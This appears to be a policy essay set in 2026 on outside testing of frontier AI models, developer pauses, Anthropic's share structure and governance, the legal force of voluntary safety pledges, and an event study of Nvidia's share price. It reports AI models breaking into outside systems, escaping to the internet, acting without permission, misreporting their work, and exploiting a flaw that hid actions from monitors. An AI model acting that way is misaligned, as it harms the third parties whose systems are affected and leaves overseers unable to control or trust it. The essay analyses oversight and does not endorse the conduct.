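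OpenAI launched the model to selected partners on the day METR published. METR was fairly relaxed about this because other benchmark scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, and it does not report having asked for more time. Still, because the result was inconclusive, an evaluator with real authority might have asked for another two weeks. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

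Complaints about short tests go back at least to April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test models, where they had once had months. The ten business days for Opus 5.5 are still far short of that. But evaluators now do more of their work away from launches than they did in 2025. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise, not tied to any launch date, in which one of its staff attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

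METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was much larger and took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 during that time. So a developer can undergo a study this long without interrupting its launches, as long as no launch depends on the results.

Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. That was too late to delay models Anthropic was already using in July, though a late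 finding can still change what a company does next.

### When testing can run alongside other work

Evaluators can start testing a model before it is finished. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, outside testers had access to snapshots from different stages of the model's training between early August and mid-September 2024. OpenAI released o1 in stages, starting on 12 September, so most of the testing overlapped with work that the company had to do anyway.

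Evaluators can use an early snapshot of a model to build test environments, learn the model's quirks and find glaring faults. They need the final version, or something very close to it, to judge safeguards that the developer adds at the end or behaviour that later training might alter. The unavoidable delay is therefore the time needed to rerun the important tests on the final model and make any repairs. It could be a few days if the evaluators have prepared well, though nobody has published a breakdown.

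Some testing has to happen before release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so if a fault is discovered a week later, the company can't remove it from the copies people already have. A developer that sells access through its own servers can still add a safeguard or switch the model off.

Testing before release also comes too late when the danger arises inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A test meant to prevent such an attack must happen before the model gets powerful tools or enters the next stage of training. A week's wait at that point can hold up all the work that follows, not just the launch.

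Longer testing just before release might not find the worst problems. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. METR said of GPT-5.6 Sol that if training teaches a model to evade its monitors, the model will look better behaved, and only deep access to the company's internal systems could reveal the evasion. In that case, more weeks of testing through an API would not help much.

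### Staff, computing power and security

Developers do not publish the resources they spend on outside testing, but some of the work involved is public. For Sol, OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards, a setup guide for outside assessors and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. Its legal and communications teams also had to approve METR's post. Anthropic wrote of its work with US and British government testers that such partnerships are most effective when the technical teams work closely together. That takes time from engineers who know the model well, and they are often the hardest to spare during a launch. But the outside teams are tiny, and one METR employee working for three weeks cannot occupy many of Anthropic's engineers.

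Security is more expensive than outside testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter isolation of its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Automated detectors check each step of a model's output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

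According to Gizmodo, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, among other staff, to security, reliability and privacy starting in early April, and let this work displace research where necessary. Not all of this work is due to outside testing, because a company whose models can break into other people's computers needs strong isolation whether or not METR tests them. Giving outside evaluators access also requires extending those protections to their accounts and equipment.

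That extra work matters, though, because outside testing can evidently cause security incidents as well as reveal them. Reuters reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and blamed them on a misconfiguration in a third-party test environment, which let Claude models reach the internet and other systems. Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, sets out practices for every organisation that tests the company's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

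### Why developers paused in 2026

Developers stopped or withheld work several times during the year, but no developer in the cases below cited an outside evaluator's finding as the reason.

| What stopped | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos | From April | Unknown, probably internal tests |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after launch | 12 June to 1 July | Government action |
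| Wide release of GPT-5.6 | From 26 June | Government action |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Security incident |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Security incident and internal tests |
| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Security incident |
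| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Internal tests |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run | November to January 2027 | Company's own decision |

The suspension of Fable 5 comes closest to an exception. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) attributes the order to a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) found during security testing at Amazon.

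If that is right, Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales because of an outsider's discovery. But the claim comes from Bright Defense, a security vendor writing after the event. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so this was not the kind of independent evaluation that the September pledges describe. Unlike METR, the government also had the power to act on the discovery. OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure that month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

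In the summer, after the break-ins, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of pre-release models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that external testing had resumed, and released Fable 5.1 the next day. It may have delayed Fable 5.1 until outside cyber tests could be done, or released it after fewer of them than usual. Anthropic has not said which, if either, is true.

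OpenAI said it paused some training in August because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs continued throughout. Astra still came out on 3 September, and OpenAI has not named any product that arrived late.

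The September pause began when a research model in training got onto the internet and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that OpenAI also abandoned that model's training. The wasted run may have been a bigger loss to OpenAI than the 11 days.

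In OpenAI's own tests, a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. Training a model to persist could plausibly also teach it to push past limits.

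The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar tendency in the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, which was more likely than older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. OpenAI may have known this when it shelved the successor, and if so, the finding could have influenced the decision. However, the company attributes the decision to its own tests, and it had released GPT-6 Astra three and a half weeks before the institute published its finding.

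Other outside findings led to repairs without any known delay. METR and Redwood discovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the two evaluators had not verified the fixes. If one of those repairs prevented a break-in that would have shut down training for two weeks, outside testing saved OpenAI time, but a list of pauses would not show it.

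METR might also have influenced Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pre-training run. When METR published its findings on 5 November about the speed of Anthropic's research, the co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of its conclusions matched his own. He promised new safety and security measures in the coming weeks, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. The postponement followed on 30 November. Anthropic may well have been planning it already, and McCandlish's agreement with METR does not show that METR persuaded him.

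Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, doubts that even a pause in developing new models would matter much commercially. "There's not going to be a material slowdown," he told the Los Angeles Times for *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. The reasoning is that customers would keep using current models while the next ones were delayed. OpenAI's two pauses fit this view, since it kept selling its existing models during both, but they were short. Anthropic's draft prospectus attributes growth in customers' usage, and so in revenue, to new models, which suggests that a pause of many months would hurt even if a two-week pause did not.

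### Release dates before and after the September pledges

Anthropic's releases came closer together around the time of the pledges. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, with gaps of 45 and 39 days. Opus 5.5 followed after 21 days, and Sonnet 5.5, from the company's cheaper line, six days later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. It released another model on 22 September but then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

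These intervals can't establish what effect the pledges had. The gaps between the OpenAI models that METR tested in 2025 ranged from 48 to 113 days, with no pledge to explain the difference. Companies also decide on launches long before they happen, and neither developer had embedded evaluators in September. METR tested Opus 5.5 under the older kind of arrangement and began before Amodei's essay, so the model's release date is not evidence of whether embedded evaluation slows a developer down.

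The release of Claude Opus 5.5 embarrassed Anthropic because it came ten days after Amodei had called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) acknowledges that the model was the company's first release since that call. According to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Anthropic explained that the call rested largely on its expectation that developers would soon be able to train models that fully automate AI research. Anthropic said that today's safeguards would not be enough for those models, but that Opus 5.5 was not one of them.

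Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work, at a lower price. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company judged the model far from able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and reported that external testing supported this judgment.

Critics see commercial motives. Opus 5.5 was meant to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra, according to Reuters, cited by Dagens PS. Anthropic's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Some analysts quoted by Hindustan Times think no leading developer would slow down if that helped a rival. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, suspected that some of the wider alarm was "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' share sales.

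Anthropic's distinction is coherent but narrower than Amodei's essay, which asked developers to slow the improvement of AI models in general. The distinction also concerns which models the company sells, whereas Amodei worried about what happens inside the laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that progress there had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

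One of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in September or October, around or after the essay's publication. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the developers could choose to stop. Anthropic first announced a delay to pre-training on 30 November, 11 weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace.

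## Who inside a company can keep or drop a pledge

Outsiders could not have forced Anthropic to postpone its November training run and cannot stop it from dropping the testing pledge it made in September. A voluntary pledge lasts as long as the people in charge want it to, so a customer deciding how far to trust one needs to know who those people are and what might change their minds. Anthropic has had to explain this in unusual detail because it was selling shares. A company files an S-1, a registration document that sets out its finances, structure and the risks to buyers, before it offers shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

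### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Mowshowitz read the S-1 closely and found that Anthropic treats the two halves of Amodei's September essay differently. It accepts embedded evaluators, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry and does not offer to slow down alone. Its core business plan is to have AI do more of the work of building better AI, and it tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Yet five weeks after the filing, it slowed down alone, by at least six weeks. Investors who relied on the S-1 would have expected less caution than they got, though six weeks is a small concession from a company with that plan.

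According to Dagens PS, Anthropic described its safety work in the September draft as resource-intensive, with an uncertain return. But it also wrote there that building trustworthy systems is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

Neither statement is strong evidence. Companies fill an S-1 with warnings partly to protect themselves, since an investor who loses money on a disclosed risk has a weak case in court. The hopeful statement is a belief about customers, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to want investors to share it.

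Some of Anthropic's risk disclosures bear on what outside testing can achieve. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's admission that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a related warning that Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research from within. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Outside evaluators would be most useful in these conditions, but they would face the same difficulty as Anthropic's own staff.

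The S-1 also casts doubt on cheaper insurance, one of the benefits economists expect from testing. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. Because nobody sells such a policy, an audit cannot lower its price, though it might still make insurance against ordinary claims cheaper.

### How control of Anthropic works

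Anthropic has five classes of shares, and most of them separate the right to vote from the right to profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them on its cover:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each and a stake in the company's value.
- Class N shares carry the same stake but normally no vote. They go mainly to business partners, who include Google and Amazon.
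- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company called Founder LLC, which belongs to seven of Anthropic's founders, holds it.
- Class T shares let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- Class E shares give employees other than the founders a vote on a few special matters.

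Google competes with Anthropic, so denying it a vote prevents it from using its stake to influence how much Anthropic spends on safety or which outsiders Anthropic lets test its models.

The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and Dario Amodei cannot control it alone. The share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders' financial stake is much smaller. Their holdings, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 13% of the company after the offering.

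Public shareholders could still affect the outcome if the founders deadlocked. According to Libnanews' *Antropico*, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote when the founders cannot reach a majority. Seven founders cannot tie unless someone abstains, but six can, so one founder's departure could leave a close decision to public shareholders.

Accounts differ on how long this arrangement lasts. Libnanews, describing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days after only three eligible founders have remained for 90 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), based on the October version, says the arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders falls below three. Under either account, the founders are likely to stay in control for as long as the present testing pledges matter.

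The trust elects four of the seven directors, a majority of one. Mowshowitz notes that the rules for one of the seats are more complicated, so the trust's hold on the board may be weaker than it looks. The founders' share decides the elections for the other seats. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, both sit on the board.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trustees can replace directors but cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. If they wanted Anthropic to keep giving METR access, they would have to elect directors who agreed with them, and those directors would have to give the order. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, the directors it elects might defend Anthropic's general mission and still let the terms of an evaluator's contract weaken.

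### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, described it as a group of experts who would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2026, a supermajority of investors could still terminate it, according to Fortune (2026).

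On Mowshowitz's reading of the structure Anthropic took to the stock market, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Outside investors matter much less than before. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and the founders have also promised most of their wealth to charity. These pledges weaken the personal motive to put the share price above safety but don't remove it, because people who pledge a fortune to charity still want that fortune to be large.

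The table uses the example of somebody who wants to end METR's access to Anthropic. This doesn't require a shareholder vote, because hiring and dismissing evaluators is an ordinary business decision. Shareholder votes matter only because they determine who sits on the board.

| Who wants to end METR's access | Who objects | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | A majority of directors | Access continues, because the board can overrule or replace him |
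| A majority of directors | The trust | Access continues if the trust replaces enough of its directors in time |
| The founders | The trust and its directors | Access continues unless employees help the founders overrule the trust |
| The founders and enough employees | The trust | Access ends |
| Every public shareholder | The founders and the trust | Access continues |
| The founders and the trust's directors | Every public shareholder | Access ends |

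Public shareholders lose in both of their rows because they cannot order Anthropic to keep or break a pledge. They can sell their shares, which would lower the price and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Their lack of control is a real protection against stock market pressure to cut corners, but it also means that investors who bought shares because of the testing pledge have no vote that could save it.

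The second row depends on how long each action takes. Management can switch off an evaluator's laptop in an afternoon, but replacing directors takes longer, and the evaluator might miss a model launch in the meantime.

Formal power can also fail when people are willing to leave. OpenAI's directors had the authority to fire Sam Altman, and they did so in November 2023. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who owned valuable shares, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried customers and investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. But its employees could also threaten to resign, and they can now vote on some questions about the trust.

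### What directors must do, and who can sue them

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, requires its directors to balance that purpose, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

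The law does not rank these three interests. Anthropic tells investors that its directors are safe from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The directors could keep METR on site at some cost to profits and defend that as a balanced decision. They could also end its access to protect trade secrets, arguing that a weaker Anthropic would do less for humanity. So the legal form protects directors who keep an expensive pledge but does little to stop them from dropping it.

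Anthropic warns shareholders that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports that the company's public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities.

Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue over a failure to strike the balance. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion, so $2 million is the much lower threshold. Many investment funds could meet it alone, and smaller investors could combine their holdings. Neither METR nor a person injured by a dangerous model could sue on this ground.

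A shareholder who sued would have few precedents to rely on. A Delaware judge ruled earlier in 2026 that a public benefit corporation need not get the highest reasonable price for its stock when it sells itself, which suggests that courts will give such boards wide discretion. The company must report on its progress towards its purpose at least every two years, but no law requires an independent check of the report. An embedded evaluator's published findings could therefore be a shareholder's best evidence.

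### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but on safety and security matters its directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the shareholders' interests. They could not properly end outside testing merely because it delayed a profitable launch. They might still end it by arguing that evaluators could leak information useful to attackers, and it would be unclear from the rule alone whether that was their real reason.

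A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards or halt a release. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's own board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger on paper because two state governments helped shape it. But it has not obviously produced stronger pledges, since OpenAI gives its evaluators less freedom than Anthropic gives METR.

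The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, but that Altman later signalled it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting. While OpenAI stays private, it has no daily share price that might fall whenever it delayed a model. It also does not have to publish an S-1, so outsiders know less about its contracts, risks and internal rules than about Anthropic's.

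OpenAI's structure could change even if the company stays private. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation.

Google, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary corporations with no public purpose in their charters that directors must weigh against profit.

| Company | Who has the decisive votes | What directors must consider when safety costs money |
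|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders on general matters; the trust for most board seats | Shareholders, people affected and the public purpose |
| OpenAI | The non-profit foundation, for board seats | On safety and security, only the mission |
| Google (through its parent, Alphabet) | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half the votes | The company and its shareholders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes | The company and its shareholders |
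| Microsoft | No single holder; the votes are widely spread | The company and its shareholders |

An ordinary board can still keep a testing pledge. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors could reasonably have thought good for the company, and testing to prevent accidents or win cautious customers easily meets that standard. A long, costly slowdown would be harder to justify, although directors could argue that a disaster would cost shareholders more.

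At Meta, the legal duty probably matters less than Zuckerberg's opinion. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, The Straits Times reports. Those shareholders had identified an expensive problem but could not outvote Zuckerberg. Microsoft's shareholders could in principle replace the whole board, which makes its pledges more sensitive to what large investment funds want, whether that is more testing or less.

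### The bills Anthropic has to pay

Mission-minded directors may still abandon a pledge if the company is running out of money. In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. Eight days later the figure was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may have to pay under agreements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Earlier reports of roughly $500 billion covered a narrower set of contracts.

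The company's revenue is large but much less certain. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Many customers pay by usage, without a long-term contract, so they can cut spending at any time. The company's five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

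Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, so if sales stopped growing, these bills would exceed revenue even before salaries. That is why investors care so much about whether the growth continues, and why managers might be tempted to bring a launch forward.

Anthropic, though, has enough money that it does not need to cancel a two-week test to stay solvent. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected another $84.6 billion from selling shares. Together, these would cover bills of $70.7 billion a year for about three years with no revenue. About $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss reported for the first nine months is an accounting charge that arose as Anthropic's valuation went up, so the loss is less alarming than it looks.

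Anthropic's cloud computing contracts put much more pressure on pledges to slow down than on pledges of outside testing, since evaluators can work while the chips are running. Anthropic owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", in the words Mowshowitz quotes. It would still owe the money if it stopped training new models for a long time. It could use the idle chips to serve existing customers, and would lose little as long as those customers kept wanting more. If they began leaving for a rival's newer model, Anthropic would lose sales while still paying for the chips.

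### How well earlier promises lasted

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause and put into effect version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities. The Trillion-Dollar Pause, an article in the newsletter itbb, lists the promise's replacements: a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

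Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That is a reasonable concern, but competitors were also racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Customers most need the assurance of a pledge when competition is intense, which is when a pledge of this kind is most likely to lapse.

The same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Withdrawing a prominent safety promise did not stop the company from raising this money, but the timing does not show that investors demanded the change.

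Anthropic's mission made the change easier to defend. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes the S-1's central argument, that the company must build more powerful AI to make AI safer. People who sincerely believe this will see falling behind as a failure of both the mission and the business. Putting them in charge protects a pledge against greed, but they could still drop it if they came to believe it had become an obstacle to safety.

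After February, Anthropic mostly attached conditions to its calls for a slowdown. On 4 June, three days after filing confidentially to sell shares, it published a report on AI that builds itself, which argued for preserving the option to slow down but made Anthropic's own pause conditional, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The testing pledge had no such condition and has lasted better so far, but it is only a few months old, and Anthropic is not known to have lost a launch because of it.

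In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders could not have detected the shortfall at the time, because only OpenAI knew how it was dividing its computing power.

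Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure compliance more broadly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They used public disclosures to score 16 companies that had joined the 2023 White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

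The scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would have received a zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, and the companies' true record is probably better than their scores. But two years after the companies made their promise, the public could not tell whether most of them had kept it. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming that the protections exist without revealing details that thieves could use.

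### When breaking a promise breaks the law

If a developer promises in good faith to admit evaluators and openly withdraws the promise a year later, investors and customers will usually have no legal claim, because changing one's mind is not fraud. Their claim is much stronger if the developer never meant to keep the promise, or if it stops admitting evaluators but keeps advertising that it does. The law therefore gives a company that wants to drop a pledge a reason to do so publicly, as Anthropic did in February.

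Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if it was important to their decision. In most cases they must also prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. An S-1 carries more risk because buyers of the shares can sue the company over an important falsehood in it without proving intent to deceive. The legal protection that listed companies normally have for forecasts also does not cover an initial public offering.

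A specific pledge carries more legal risk than a vague one. If Anthropic had stated in its S-1 that evaluators could read all its internal safety reports, when they could read only half, a court could check that claim. But a belief that the market will reward trustworthy AI is so general that investors would struggle to prove it false. A cautious lawyer will therefore steer a company towards vague pledges, which tell customers the least.

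The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Los Angeles Times reports that the FTC accused Google in 2011 of deceptively breaching users' privacy, and a year later of breaching the privacy of people who used Apple's Safari browser. Google settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $22.5 million in the second, then a record, because the FTC said it had violated a legal order that came with the first settlement. An AI developer that misled customers about outside testing could likewise settle a first case and pay little until a second offence.

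California's 2025 law on frontier AI goes further. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use outside assessors, and forbids false or misleading statements about their compliance. A developer can still change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and explain why. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Bad publicity and the risk of private lawsuits would probably deter the company more than the fine.

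Under audit laws such as Illinois's, a company no longer decides whether to keep outside testing. If every developer above a certain size must undergo an outside audit, Anthropic's founders, trustees and employees cannot vote to end the audits, and directors may not weigh the legal duty against profit as they may with a pledge. Rivals covered by the law also have to bear the cost and delay, which answers Kaplan's objection to committing alone. But a state audit requirement will not bind a Chinese developer that sells nothing in the state.

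A required audit may still be shallower than a voluntary one. Lawmakers have to write a rule that every large developer can meet, and it would be unusual for them to require the desks, laptops and conversations with staff that METR has at Anthropic. A developer could then comply with the law and quietly drop the deeper arrangement. If it had included that arrangement in its published framework, it would at least have to explain dropping it.

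## How share prices responded

Public shareholders cannot preserve or end a testing pledge by voting, but they can sell their shares, as can the shareholders of every listed company that depends on AI. Share prices therefore give a rough idea of how investors value a piece of news. They are unusually hard to interpret for testing pledges because Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that promised the most in September 2026, had no listed shares at the time.

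### How an event study works

A share can fall 3% on the day of an announcement simply because the whole market fell. An event study, the method behind the share-price findings on environmental pledges, corrects for this. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, defines the abnormal return as the share's actual return minus the return investors would have expected without the event. In the most common version,

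abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. The other two numbers describe how the share normally behaves. Beta (β) is its sensitivity to the market, so a share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. Alpha (α) is its average daily return when the market is flat, which is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the event, and normally leave out the event itself so that it doesn't distort the estimates.

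The method assumes that investors absorb news quickly, so the choice of date matters. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, recommend studying as short a period as possible, starting from the day the market first learns the news. If investors had guessed the news a week earlier, much of the price reaction would already have happened and the study would underestimate the effect.

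The share price response to a single event is weak evidence. MacKinlay considers a test on one event unlikely to be useful, and his own example pools 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. On days with good news, their shares rose by an average of 0.97% more than market movements could explain, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The error is that small because the average covers roughly 200 good-news announcements. For one company on one day, it implies a typical random movement of about 1.5%.

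### Nvidia on 14 September

Amodei published his call to slow down on Saturday 12 September, so Monday the 14th was the first day on which American investors could trade on it. Nvidia, whose chips most developers use to train their models, closed 3.4% lower, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.48%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). Eleven days later, Google Finance (2026) listed Nvidia's beta as 2.22. With alpha set to zero:

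expected return = 2.22 × −0.48% = −1.1%

abnormal return = −3.4% − (−1.1%) = −2.3%

Nvidia has about 24.1 billion shares and closed at $210.96. It therefore lost about $180 billion in market value that day, of which roughly $120 billion was abnormal.

Nvidia's abnormal return depends on the beta assumed. It would be −2.7% with a beta of 1.5 and −2.0% with a beta of 3. Nvidia's fall also lowers the index used for comparison. If Nvidia makes up 7% of the S&P 500, its fall accounts for about half of the index's. Comparing Nvidia with the rest of the index instead gives an abnormal return of −2.8%.

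Nvidia's 2.3% fall is only about one and a half times the random daily movement in MacKinlay's example. Researchers usually want about twice that movement before they rule out chance, and Nvidia's share price varies more than most, so its fall alone does not prove that investors reacted to anything. The Philadelphia index of chip companies fell 5.9%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the index's 30 companies are similar, so their shares falling together on one day is closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

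### Who lost and who gained

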